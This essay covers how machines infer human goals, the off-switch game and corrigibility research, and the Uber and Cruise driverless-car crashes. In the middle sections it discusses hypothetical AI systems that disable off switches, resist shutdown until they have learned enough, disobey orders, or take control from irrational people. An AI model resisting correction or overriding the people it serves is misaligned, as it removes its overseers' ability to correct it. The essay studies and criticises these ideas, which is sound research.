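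Suppose somebody in a café takes two steps toward the coffee and away from the tea. Let β be 2, and let a step be worth 1 if it leads toward the drink the person wants and 0 if it leads toward the other. For a person who wants coffee, a step toward the coffee has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and a step toward the tea has a weight of exp(0), or 1. They therefore step toward the coffee with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. A person who wants tea does so with probability 0.12. The probability of two such steps is about 0.776 if the person wants coffee and 0.014 if they want tea. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants coffee is now 0.776/(0.776 + 0.014), or about 0.98.

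Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether people judge goals in roughly this way. They told 16 people that a dot was an intelligent alien and showed them short films of it moving through a simple maze toward one of three places, marked A, B and C. Each film paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some films the alien went around a wall instead of through a gap in it. Viewers then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's latest moves suited both equally well, presumably because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

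In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared people's answers with the predictions of three versions of the model and of a crude rule based only on the latest move. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

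| Assumption about the alien | Goal so far | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may visit another place on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version in each experiment fit very well, but the crude rule did nearly as well in the first, and no version was best in all three. The best value of β also varied, from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5 in the third. The results are good evidence that people expect others to take efficient routes to their goals, but weaker evidence about which goals people consider, because the researchers told everyone that the dot was an intelligent being and marked the candidate goals in the first two experiments.

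A program of this kind represents a goal separately from the path and attributes it to a particular alien, so it reaches the third level of understanding in a very limited way. It does this by planning with the alien's goal, much as simulation theory says people do with each other's goals. The only goal of its own that it might need is to get the answer right.

### When somebody defeats their own aims

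Now suppose that β is −2. This describes a person who reliably acts against their own aims, stepping toward what they want with a probability of only 0.12. The same two steps toward coffee now make it about 0.98 likely that the person wants tea.

An observer who is unsure whether a person is competent or self-defeating cannot find out by watching for longer. If β is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the probability that the person wants coffee stays at 0.5 after any number of steps, because each step fits a competent coffee drinker exactly as well as a self-defeating tea drinker. If the observer starts 99% sure that β is 2, that probability can approach 0.99 but never pass it.

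Both explanations also predict the same next step, toward the coffee. The difference between them matters for a robot designed to bring the person a drink, but not for an observer who only wants to know where the person will go.

People rarely act directly against their own goals, but they often make milder systematic errors. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A program that treats errors as random noise would mistake this effect for a difference in taste.

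*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that an observer cannot distinguish what people want from how well they pursue it from behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward function entirely. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

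Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. Suppose a woman buys a coffee every morning on her way to work. These three "degenerate" explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants nothing at all and just follows her routine.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and always succeeds.
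- She wants, at every moment, to avoid doing what she is doing, and always fails.

They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the program for the simplest explanation of the woman's behaviour, whatever it is, gives what she would do in each situation. A programmer can turn this program into the first degenerate explanation by adding a short instruction that sets all her rewards to zero. For the second, the instruction gives one point to the action the program predicts and nothing to any other. The third reverses the second. Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation, however complicated her behaviour is.

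The correct explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the woman's wants and another in front of her planner, the two cancel out. The new explanation is that she hates coffee and is very bad at avoiding it, and it is almost as simple as the correct one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But a complicated explanation can still be the simplest one available. A similar trick would replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that happens, which gives us little reason to stop looking for laws. If wants and biases are what make the woman predictable, the correct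 explanation may be the shortest, and the degenerate ones may be short only because they contain it.

Even so, the mirror image remains a problem because it differs from the correct explanation by only a few symbols, and which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language. A preference for simplicity is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether somebody loves coffee or hates it.

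Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he bets as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, somebody could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would have to know that the variable named "cards" really refers to cards, which is the question Searle raised about all programs. With a human Alice, they would have to find the equivalent variable in her brain.

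### The principle of charity

Philosophers met a similar problem in the study of language. Suppose a stranger looks out at the rain and says a word you don't know. The word may mean "rain", or it may mean "sunshine" and the stranger may be mistaken. You can't work out what the word means without knowing what the stranger believes, or what the stranger believes without knowing what the word means. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume the speaker is mostly right, which is known as the principle of charity. Even with this assumption, philosophers in this tradition argue that no interpretation is uniquely correct, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*.

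In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis extended the principle of charity to desires. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is that we should interpret Karl as believing and wanting what we would in his place, assuming he shares our basic values and our way of learning from experience. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour reasonable.

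In the café, the second principle means assuming that β is positive. Programs that infer goals usually have this assumption built in. *Adaptive Social Learning Using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, uses the same exponential rule and requires β to be greater than zero. Lewis's first principle also counts against the hypotheses that the woman wants nothing or wants only to do whatever she is doing, because few of us would be like that in her place.

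Charity can also mislead. The 14-month-olds who offered crackers to an adult who liked broccoli were, in effect, too charitable, because they assumed she shared their taste. McGinn (1986), in *Radical Interpretation and Epistemology*, objected to Davidson that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds could not arise, which he thought absurd. This is an objection to charity as a guarantee of truth, and an interpreter can still use charity to make a first guess and correct it later.

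Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Yet people constantly judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions probably come from a common nature. Lewis reached a related view in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that his original question would be the right one only if Karl were a unique being.

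The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Some disputes about what a person "really" wants may therefore have no answer that everyone would accept. In *Preferences as an Instinctive Stance*, Armstrong treats attributing preferences as a stance that people take toward each other. This stance resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but its purpose is to find out what people prefer so that somebody can satisfy those preferences, rather than to predict what people will do.

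If people get these assumptions from their shared nature, a machine has to get them some other way, but that doesn't mean it needs to have wants. The assumption that people rarely walk away from what they want is about people, so a program can use it without wanting anything.

### Where a machine could get the missing assumptions

A program can use a model of human error to infer goals that a person's behaviour works against. An engineer who knows that people give too much weight to the present can include this in the program's model of how people plan, and the program can then infer that a man who keeps putting off the dentist still wants healthy teeth. Owain Evans and colleagues built programs of this kind in 2015. But somebody has to specify the errors correctly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what they want. Without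 strong assumptions about how the person learns, an observer can recover only their favourite action in each situation, not how much they prefer it to the others. An observer who assumes the exponential rule can bound the error in their estimate of the person's rewards. But the rule does not describe people well, since to follow it exactly a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly and still choose at random.

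Economists face the same trade-off when they infer preferences from what people buy or how they work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of rewards, beliefs and patience. Sometimes, though, a researcher can reasonably treat the reward as known and work out the beliefs. For example, a player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so their choice of serve can reveal what they believe.

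A machine could also just ask people which of two things they prefer. Developers train language models in much this way, by having people compare pairs of answers. But comparisons are choices too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes three influences on them: how much better one option is, how much attention the person pays to the difference, and any pull toward a default. In its model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option is

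attention × difference in value + default

Suppose somebody picks coffee over tea 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. In a simple model, the log-odds equal the person's attention times the difference in value, plus any pull toward a default. Coffee may be worth 1 more to them, with an attention of 2 and no default (2 × 1 + 0). Or tea may be worth 1 more, with the same attention and a pull of 4 toward coffee because it stands at the front of the counter (2 × −1 + 4). Both explanations fit the data equally well, and neither a larger model nor more choices of the same kind would show which is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that human feedback only partly determines the rewards developers infer from it, although those rewards can produce useful systems.

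If the tea is moved to the front and the person now picks it, the default was probably responsible for the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no experiment can rule out another explanation, that the person has a deep desire for whatever is at the front of the counter. But dismissing that explanation requires only a very modest assumption, which suggests that the problem is less hopeless in practice than the theorem alone would indicate.

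Language may be the richest source of such assumptions. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) trained a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. When a user guides the arm along a curved path, the curve might mean "avoid the laptop", "keep close to the person" or nothing. The instruction "Stay away" is also ambiguous on its own. A language model compares the curve with the shortest path, infers that the user probably means the laptop, and identifies which features of the scene the learning program should ignore. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine instructions with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It still assumes that the user follows the exponential rule, so the language model mainly helps infer what the user cares about, not how the user makes mistakes.

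Language models can also supply the terms in Bayes' rule. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model suggested which goals were likely before the program weighed the evidence. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates how likely an action is, given a goal and a belief. The text such a model learns from includes many descriptions of people who forgot to do what they intended or regretted what they did.

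Taken strictly, the theorem also applies to talking and writing, because they are behaviour too. A person who reliably defeats their own aims might ask for tea whenever they want coffee. The machine therefore has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which no amount of text can prove. But this one assumption lets the machine use much of what people have worked out about each other's wants and weaknesses, so making it is far less demanding than supplying a complete list of human biases. What people say about themselves still needs some correction. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

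Two studies give reasons for caution about relying on language models. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of exactly equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They added that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, and 28 to 26. Those choices don't show a preference for Tenits, since anyone would take the larger sum, yet the models then leaned toward Tenits in their own choices as if they did. Both models are well behind the best current ones, so the error may not persist, but a program that infers wants from behaviour must avoid errors of this kind. *Large Language Models Are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models decide more consistently and rationally than people do. A program that asked a language model what it would do in somebody's place could therefore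 underestimate how often that person makes mistakes. The model might answer more accurately if asked what the person would do.

Even a machine with the right assumptions would see people act on only a small part of what they care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that it could infer the rest from how values relate to one another. A grandmother may never have done anything about the river near her grandchildren's school, but if she cares about their health and learns that the river is poisoned, she will presumably want it cleaned. A program that knew she cared about their health and knew the relevant facts could predict this before she acted.

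Mistakes in this kind of inference become dangerous when a machine acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the mild example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the products, concludes that they really like those products. Correct inference can also be dangerous. If a robot works out that a man wants a long life and that his smoking is a mistake, it has a reason to hide his cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude more generally that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from an irrational person. A robot that remained unsure what the man wanted might have a reason to leave the decision to him.

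## The off-switch game, in which a robot's only goal is a person's unknown goal

A robot that is unsure what a person wants can gain by leaving the decision to that person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved this for a simple game between one person and one robot. The paper was a response to the argument that a capable machine will stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal, because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

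### Learning about coffee without wanting it

The game is a simple case of the framework in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A machine that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function and may adopt it as its own. This works for a program that learns to fly a model helicopter from an expert pilot, but a robot that learned this way from somebody's morning routine would want coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the person and the robot share one reward function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. Its goal throughout is to maximize her reward, so when it learns that she wants coffee, it brings her some.

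The shared score also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the example of Harriet, who makes two items of stationery while a robot called Robbie watches. Robbie then chooses whether to make 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Harriet's values for a paper clip and a staple add up to $1, but Robbie does not know how much she values each. Suppose she values a paper clip at 48 cents and a staple at 52. On her own, she would make two staples. But Robbie would then make 90 more, worth $46.80 to her, when 50 of each would be worth $50. She does better to make one of each, from which Robbie can infer that she values them about equally.

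A robot would misread Harriet if it assumed she was acting as if she were alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a further limit. If the best action for a person's real goal is also a best action for some other goal, the robot cannot become certain of the real goal from seeing the person take it, however reliably the person acts.

### Act, switch off or ask

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to the person. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

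Suppose the travel assistant has found a room in Lisbon for the woman who has slept badly. It calculates a probability of 0.8 that she would be glad of the room, which would be worth +10 to her, and a probability of 0.2 that she would hate it, which would be worth −20. Its choices have these expected values:

- Booking the room at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Asking her: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

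Asking is worth more because she will refuse the room if she would hate it, so the −20 outcome never happens. If the person always chooses correctly, asking is worth the expected value of max(*U*, 0), because she picks the better outcome in each case. Deciding without her is worth only max(expected *U*, 0), because the robot must make one choice for every case. Whatever the probabilities, asking is never worth less than deciding without her, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

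A robot that is certain the room is worth +10 gains nothing by asking. Booking right away and asking first are both worth 10, and asking is worth less if she might refuse by mistake.

To be safe in this way, the robot must represent the woman as wanting something and know that it doesn't know what she wants. If it treated being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting would be worth 4 multiplied by the chance that nothing struck, which is never more than 4. The robot gains by waiting only because her decision depends on what she wants. So unlike the Roomba, this robot has to represent a person to be safe. But its understanding of her can be very incomplete, because it doesn't need to know whether she would like the room, only that she is a better judge of that than it is.

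The robot also needs no desire beyond wanting her to get what she wants. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* contrasts it with an employee, who has to be offered wages because they have other interests, whereas the robot "has no interests of its own". On the action-based theory of desire, the robot does want her to get what she wants. It doesn't have to like quiet rooms or care about its own survival. If the program that divided the valley's water had been unsure whether the households mattered, it would have had a reason to show somebody the plan first.

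### When the person makes mistakes

People do not always choose correctly. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the room is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that she would be glad of the room | Value of booking at once | Value of asking, if she never errs | Asking is better if her error rate is below |
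|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | (never better) |

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for a customer. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so the robot is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot will book without asking. Such an error rate is easy to imagine, since people mishear, lie and deceive themselves about what they want.

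Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were less pessimistic about errors because they assumed people mostly make them when little is at stake. They modeled this with the same exponential rule used in the programs that infer goals. With β at 0.1, the woman would wrongly refuse a good room 27% of the time and wrongly accept a bad one 12% of the time. Asking would then be worth about 5.4, still better than 4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

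A refusal can also be a mistake because the person lacks information. The woman may turn down a room on a noisy street without knowing that the room faces a courtyard at the back. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies games in which the players may not see the whole situation. An assistant that knows about the courtyard has a reason to tell her. If it can't tell her, it has the same reason to ignore her refusal as if she had misheard.

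A robot should sometimes not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, learns from them what the person wants, and can disobey. It proves that the best such robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best one. If the person makes mistakes, the robot can average them out over many orders and eventually choose better than the person does. The worse the person is at giving orders, the more the robot can eventually improve on them, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

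This argument for disobedience holds only if the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than one that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many are consistent with its model. If too many look like mistakes, it keeps obeying. For now, they advise erring on the side of obedience.

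### A robot with a wrong formula

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer gets one sign wrong. In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is always worth 1. The correct formula for the risky action's value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1, but one robot in ten is mistakenly given 2 + 52θ.

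Suppose θ is 1 and the person orders a faulty robot to shut down. The robot may well infer from the order that θ is 1, but it carries on because it calculates that the risky action is worth 54. This happens in 5% of games and the person loses 50 each time, which averages 2.5 per game. Since nobody can gain more than 2 in any game, the person would be better off without the robot, whatever orders they gave. Learning what the person wants does not help, because the robot puts what it learns into the wrong formula.

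If the programmer instead writes a separate instruction that makes the robot obey any shutdown order, the person can gain 0.9 per game on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down also fails, because even a robot with the correct formula will then shut down instead of working. Carey also finds a flaw in Milli and colleagues' test. A robot that cannot tell two of the person's actions apart, such as ordering it to shut down and ordering it to carry on, may find that it predicts every order perfectly.

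Carey does not dispute the theorem, but he objects that it assumes the robot has the correct beliefs, while an off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong. He would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, works even if the rest of the program contains large errors, and gives the robot no reason to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one.

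### A robot with nothing left to learn

If a robot defers because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring once it has learned enough. In *Human Compatible*, Russell accepts this and describes two ways it could happen. If the robot's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to Harriet's true preferences, it will eventually become certain of them. It will then do exactly what she would have done, and she will never want to switch it off. But if its initial beliefs rule out her true preferences, it will become certain of something false. Suppose Robbie assumes she values a paper clip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she values it at 12 cents. Robbie will become certain that the value is 25 cents and will stop asking her.

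With higher stakes, the same mistake could be a disaster. Russell imagines a robot that manages the climate and takes into account that people care about sea levels, temperature and rainfall. If nobody has allowed for people also caring about the colour of the sky, the robot will turn the sky orange to improve the rest slightly. His remedy is never to rule out any preference that somebody could logically have. When the robot cannot explain people's choices, it should infer that they care about something it has not yet accounted for. Russell knew of no working robot of this kind in 2019.

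Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the problem is more fundamental. He and Russell argued about it on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The blog's example is an AI that has wrongly concluded that people want the universe full of paper clips and is unsure only about the colour. The programmers tell it to shut down, since they know which colour people like best. But the AI would do better to resist until it has found out the colour, and then make the paper clips. Yudkowsky thinks it would defend itself from the start, because it could foresee a time when it had learned all it could. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar gap. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's wants only from the off switch, and a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide.

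Russell replied that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paper clips. He also argued that people might object to the AI resisting while it learns, so an uncertain AI would have a reason to ask about that too. He added that if the AI's preferences ended up slightly different from ours, and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they could on their own. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule that anyone now knows how to state would settle on something very far from human values.

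Russell's own earlier argument gives reason to doubt his last reply, which assumes that a small mistake about what people want leads to a small loss. The program in the valley was right about the harvest and wrong about only one other thing, yet it cut off the households' water. A designer also can't count on further observation to correct the mistake, because behaviour alone does not reveal what people want. Yudkowsky has not shown that every learning rule must fail, but he is right that uncertainty protects people only while the robot still considers their actual wants possible. Neth reaches a similar conclusion by considering human error. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, but whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs, which are presumably just as hard to get right.

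Designing the robot to stay permanently unsure of the person's goal would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with exaggerated doubts cannot tell which actions are worth proposing, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Some recent work changes what the robot is uncertain about. In the original game, the woman knows exactly what the room is worth to her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing incomplete preferences, where a person may be unable to rank two options. Other researchers have tried to make robots defer without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, ranks obeying a shutdown order above the robot's task. It also proves that a robot may defer without doing good,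 or the reverse.

### Getting language models to ask

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also doubted that anyone knew how to build these games into systems trained by deep learning. There has since been progress. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a program that helps a person in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible goals the person has. Minecraft is still far simpler than a household.

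Researchers are also trying to get language models to ask when a request is unclear. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model rates how unclear each request is, from 0 to 1, before it acts. A request scores 0 if it allows only one correct solution, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice the user probably has an unstated preference about, and 1 if it lacks critical details. The model must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. It is instructed to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option.

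*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a separate model to read the conversation and decide whether to ask one short question. The model must not repeat a question or ask for anything the assistant could look up. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) considers what to do when the user will answer only a few questions, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) considers when to ask them during a long task. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) treats clarifying a task as a decision problem with hidden information. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also reduces to this mathematical form.

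A fixed threshold is a crude substitute for the calculation in the off-switch game. Questions take up people's time, and Russell notes that a robot should ask less often when its questions are more of a burden. In the Lisbon example, asking adds 4 to the expected value, so it is worthwhile if the interruption takes away less than that. If the assistant is 99% sure that the woman would be glad of the room, asking adds only 0.2, and it should probably book without asking. But if a mistake would leave her 500 worse off instead of 20, asking adds 5 at the same 1% doubt. A rule based only on how unclear the request is would treat the two cases alike.

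Whether the model asks also depends on its own estimate of its uncertainty. A model that wrongly gives a vague request a score of 0.1 will not ask, just as Robbie stops asking once he is sure of the wrong price. A model that does ask still decides what to do with the answer. Neth points out that a robot can value information without deferring. With an error rate of 2%, the robot in his hotel example would be willing to hear the customer's answer but would book the room whatever she said. Clarifying questions can prevent many misunderstandings, but they do not give the user the control that a working off switch would.

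## Driverless cars and pedestrians

A driverless car cannot ask a pedestrian what she is about to do, and it often has only a few seconds to act. Companies have put such cars on public roads anyway, with software that may represent only where a pedestrian is and where she is likely to go next. The cars' record is the best practical evidence of how much a machine must understand people to act safely around them.

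### From detection to a plan

Most driverless cars repeat four steps many times a second. They detect objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They classify each object, for instance as a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. They predict its path, then plan a course and speed that avoid it. A Roomba skips the two middle steps and treats people like any other obstacle.

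Engineers often call the third step predicting a pedestrian's intention, but the software usually predicts a path, not a commitment in the philosophers' sense. A man at the kerb may have decided to cross, or he may be waiting for a friend. The software can distinguish these cases only by visible signs, such as his speed or the direction he is facing.

Once a pedestrian is moving, a driverless car can often use simple arithmetic to determine whether to brake. Suppose a woman is 12 feet from the car's lane and walking toward it at 4 feet a second, so she will reach it in 3 seconds. A car 200 feet away at 44 mph covers about 65 feet a second and will get there in 3.1 seconds. The car should brake whether she is going home or chasing a dog. But the calculation requires her speed, so the car must keep a record of where she was a moment ago.

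The cars that Uber was testing in 2018 also gave objects a "goal", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). If the software classified something in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it generally gave it the goal of continuing along that lane. It then used the goal and the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Because the software based the goal on the object's category, two cyclists in the same lane could get the same goal even if one was about to turn into her driveway. The programs that infer an alien's destination in a maze, by contrast, compare several goals to see which best explains its route. Despite the word "goal", Uber's software was predicting movement, the second of the four levels of understanding.

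### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg (Fortune, 2019), 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no pedestrian crossing where she walked. The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
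|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

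Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same label long enough to predict movement, its predicted path for her ran along the road, as it would for a car or a cyclist, but she was walking across it.

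The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the right label might not have been enough. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could still use their speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". People at Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators' training covered jaywalking, and they told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

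The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms and the operator could take over. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. By then even the hardest braking Uber allowed would not have prevented the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. The car sounded an alarm, began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph.

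A simpler system would probably have saved her. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of how she might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when British researchers restaged the crash with a dummy, the standard car also either missed it or slowed down a great deal. Volvo's system only had to recognise a person on a collision course and brake, which did not require working out where she was going or why.

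Uber later removed the one-second wait, made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and added crossing outside a crosswalk to a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

Human mistakes also contributed to the crash. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. Herzberg crossed in the dark, near signs directing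 pedestrians to the crossing, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement.

The operator's failure was a common one. Research that the NTSB cites shows that people are very poor at watching for rare faults in an automatic system, and get worse as the system improves. Yet Uber relied on human judgement for this task to make up for the software's limited model of pedestrians.

### San Francisco, October 2023

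The second crash involved a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later gave California's regulators a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Smith (2024) cautions that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. That is a reason to treat the report's conclusions about the company's motives with care. Its account of the crash, however, rests largely on data and video from the car, and much of that account is unflattering to Cruise.

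On the evening of 2 October, a woman walked onto a crossing against the signal. The Cruise car had been tracking her for about half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. She crossed in front of it and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The Cruise software had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

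The Nissan threw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. That was the last moment when braking could have prevented the second collision. The Cruise car began to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers take two to three seconds to react to something unexpected at night.

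The car's next actions are harder to excuse. It stopped within two seconds, but the software had lost track of where she was and wrongly classified the crash as an impact to the car's side. It was programmed to respond to that kind of side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software treated it as an unacceptable place to stop. The car set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

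A camera on the car's left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. As her body resisted the car's movement, one rear wheel began to turn out of step with the others. The software registered a mechanical fault, which caused the car to stop.

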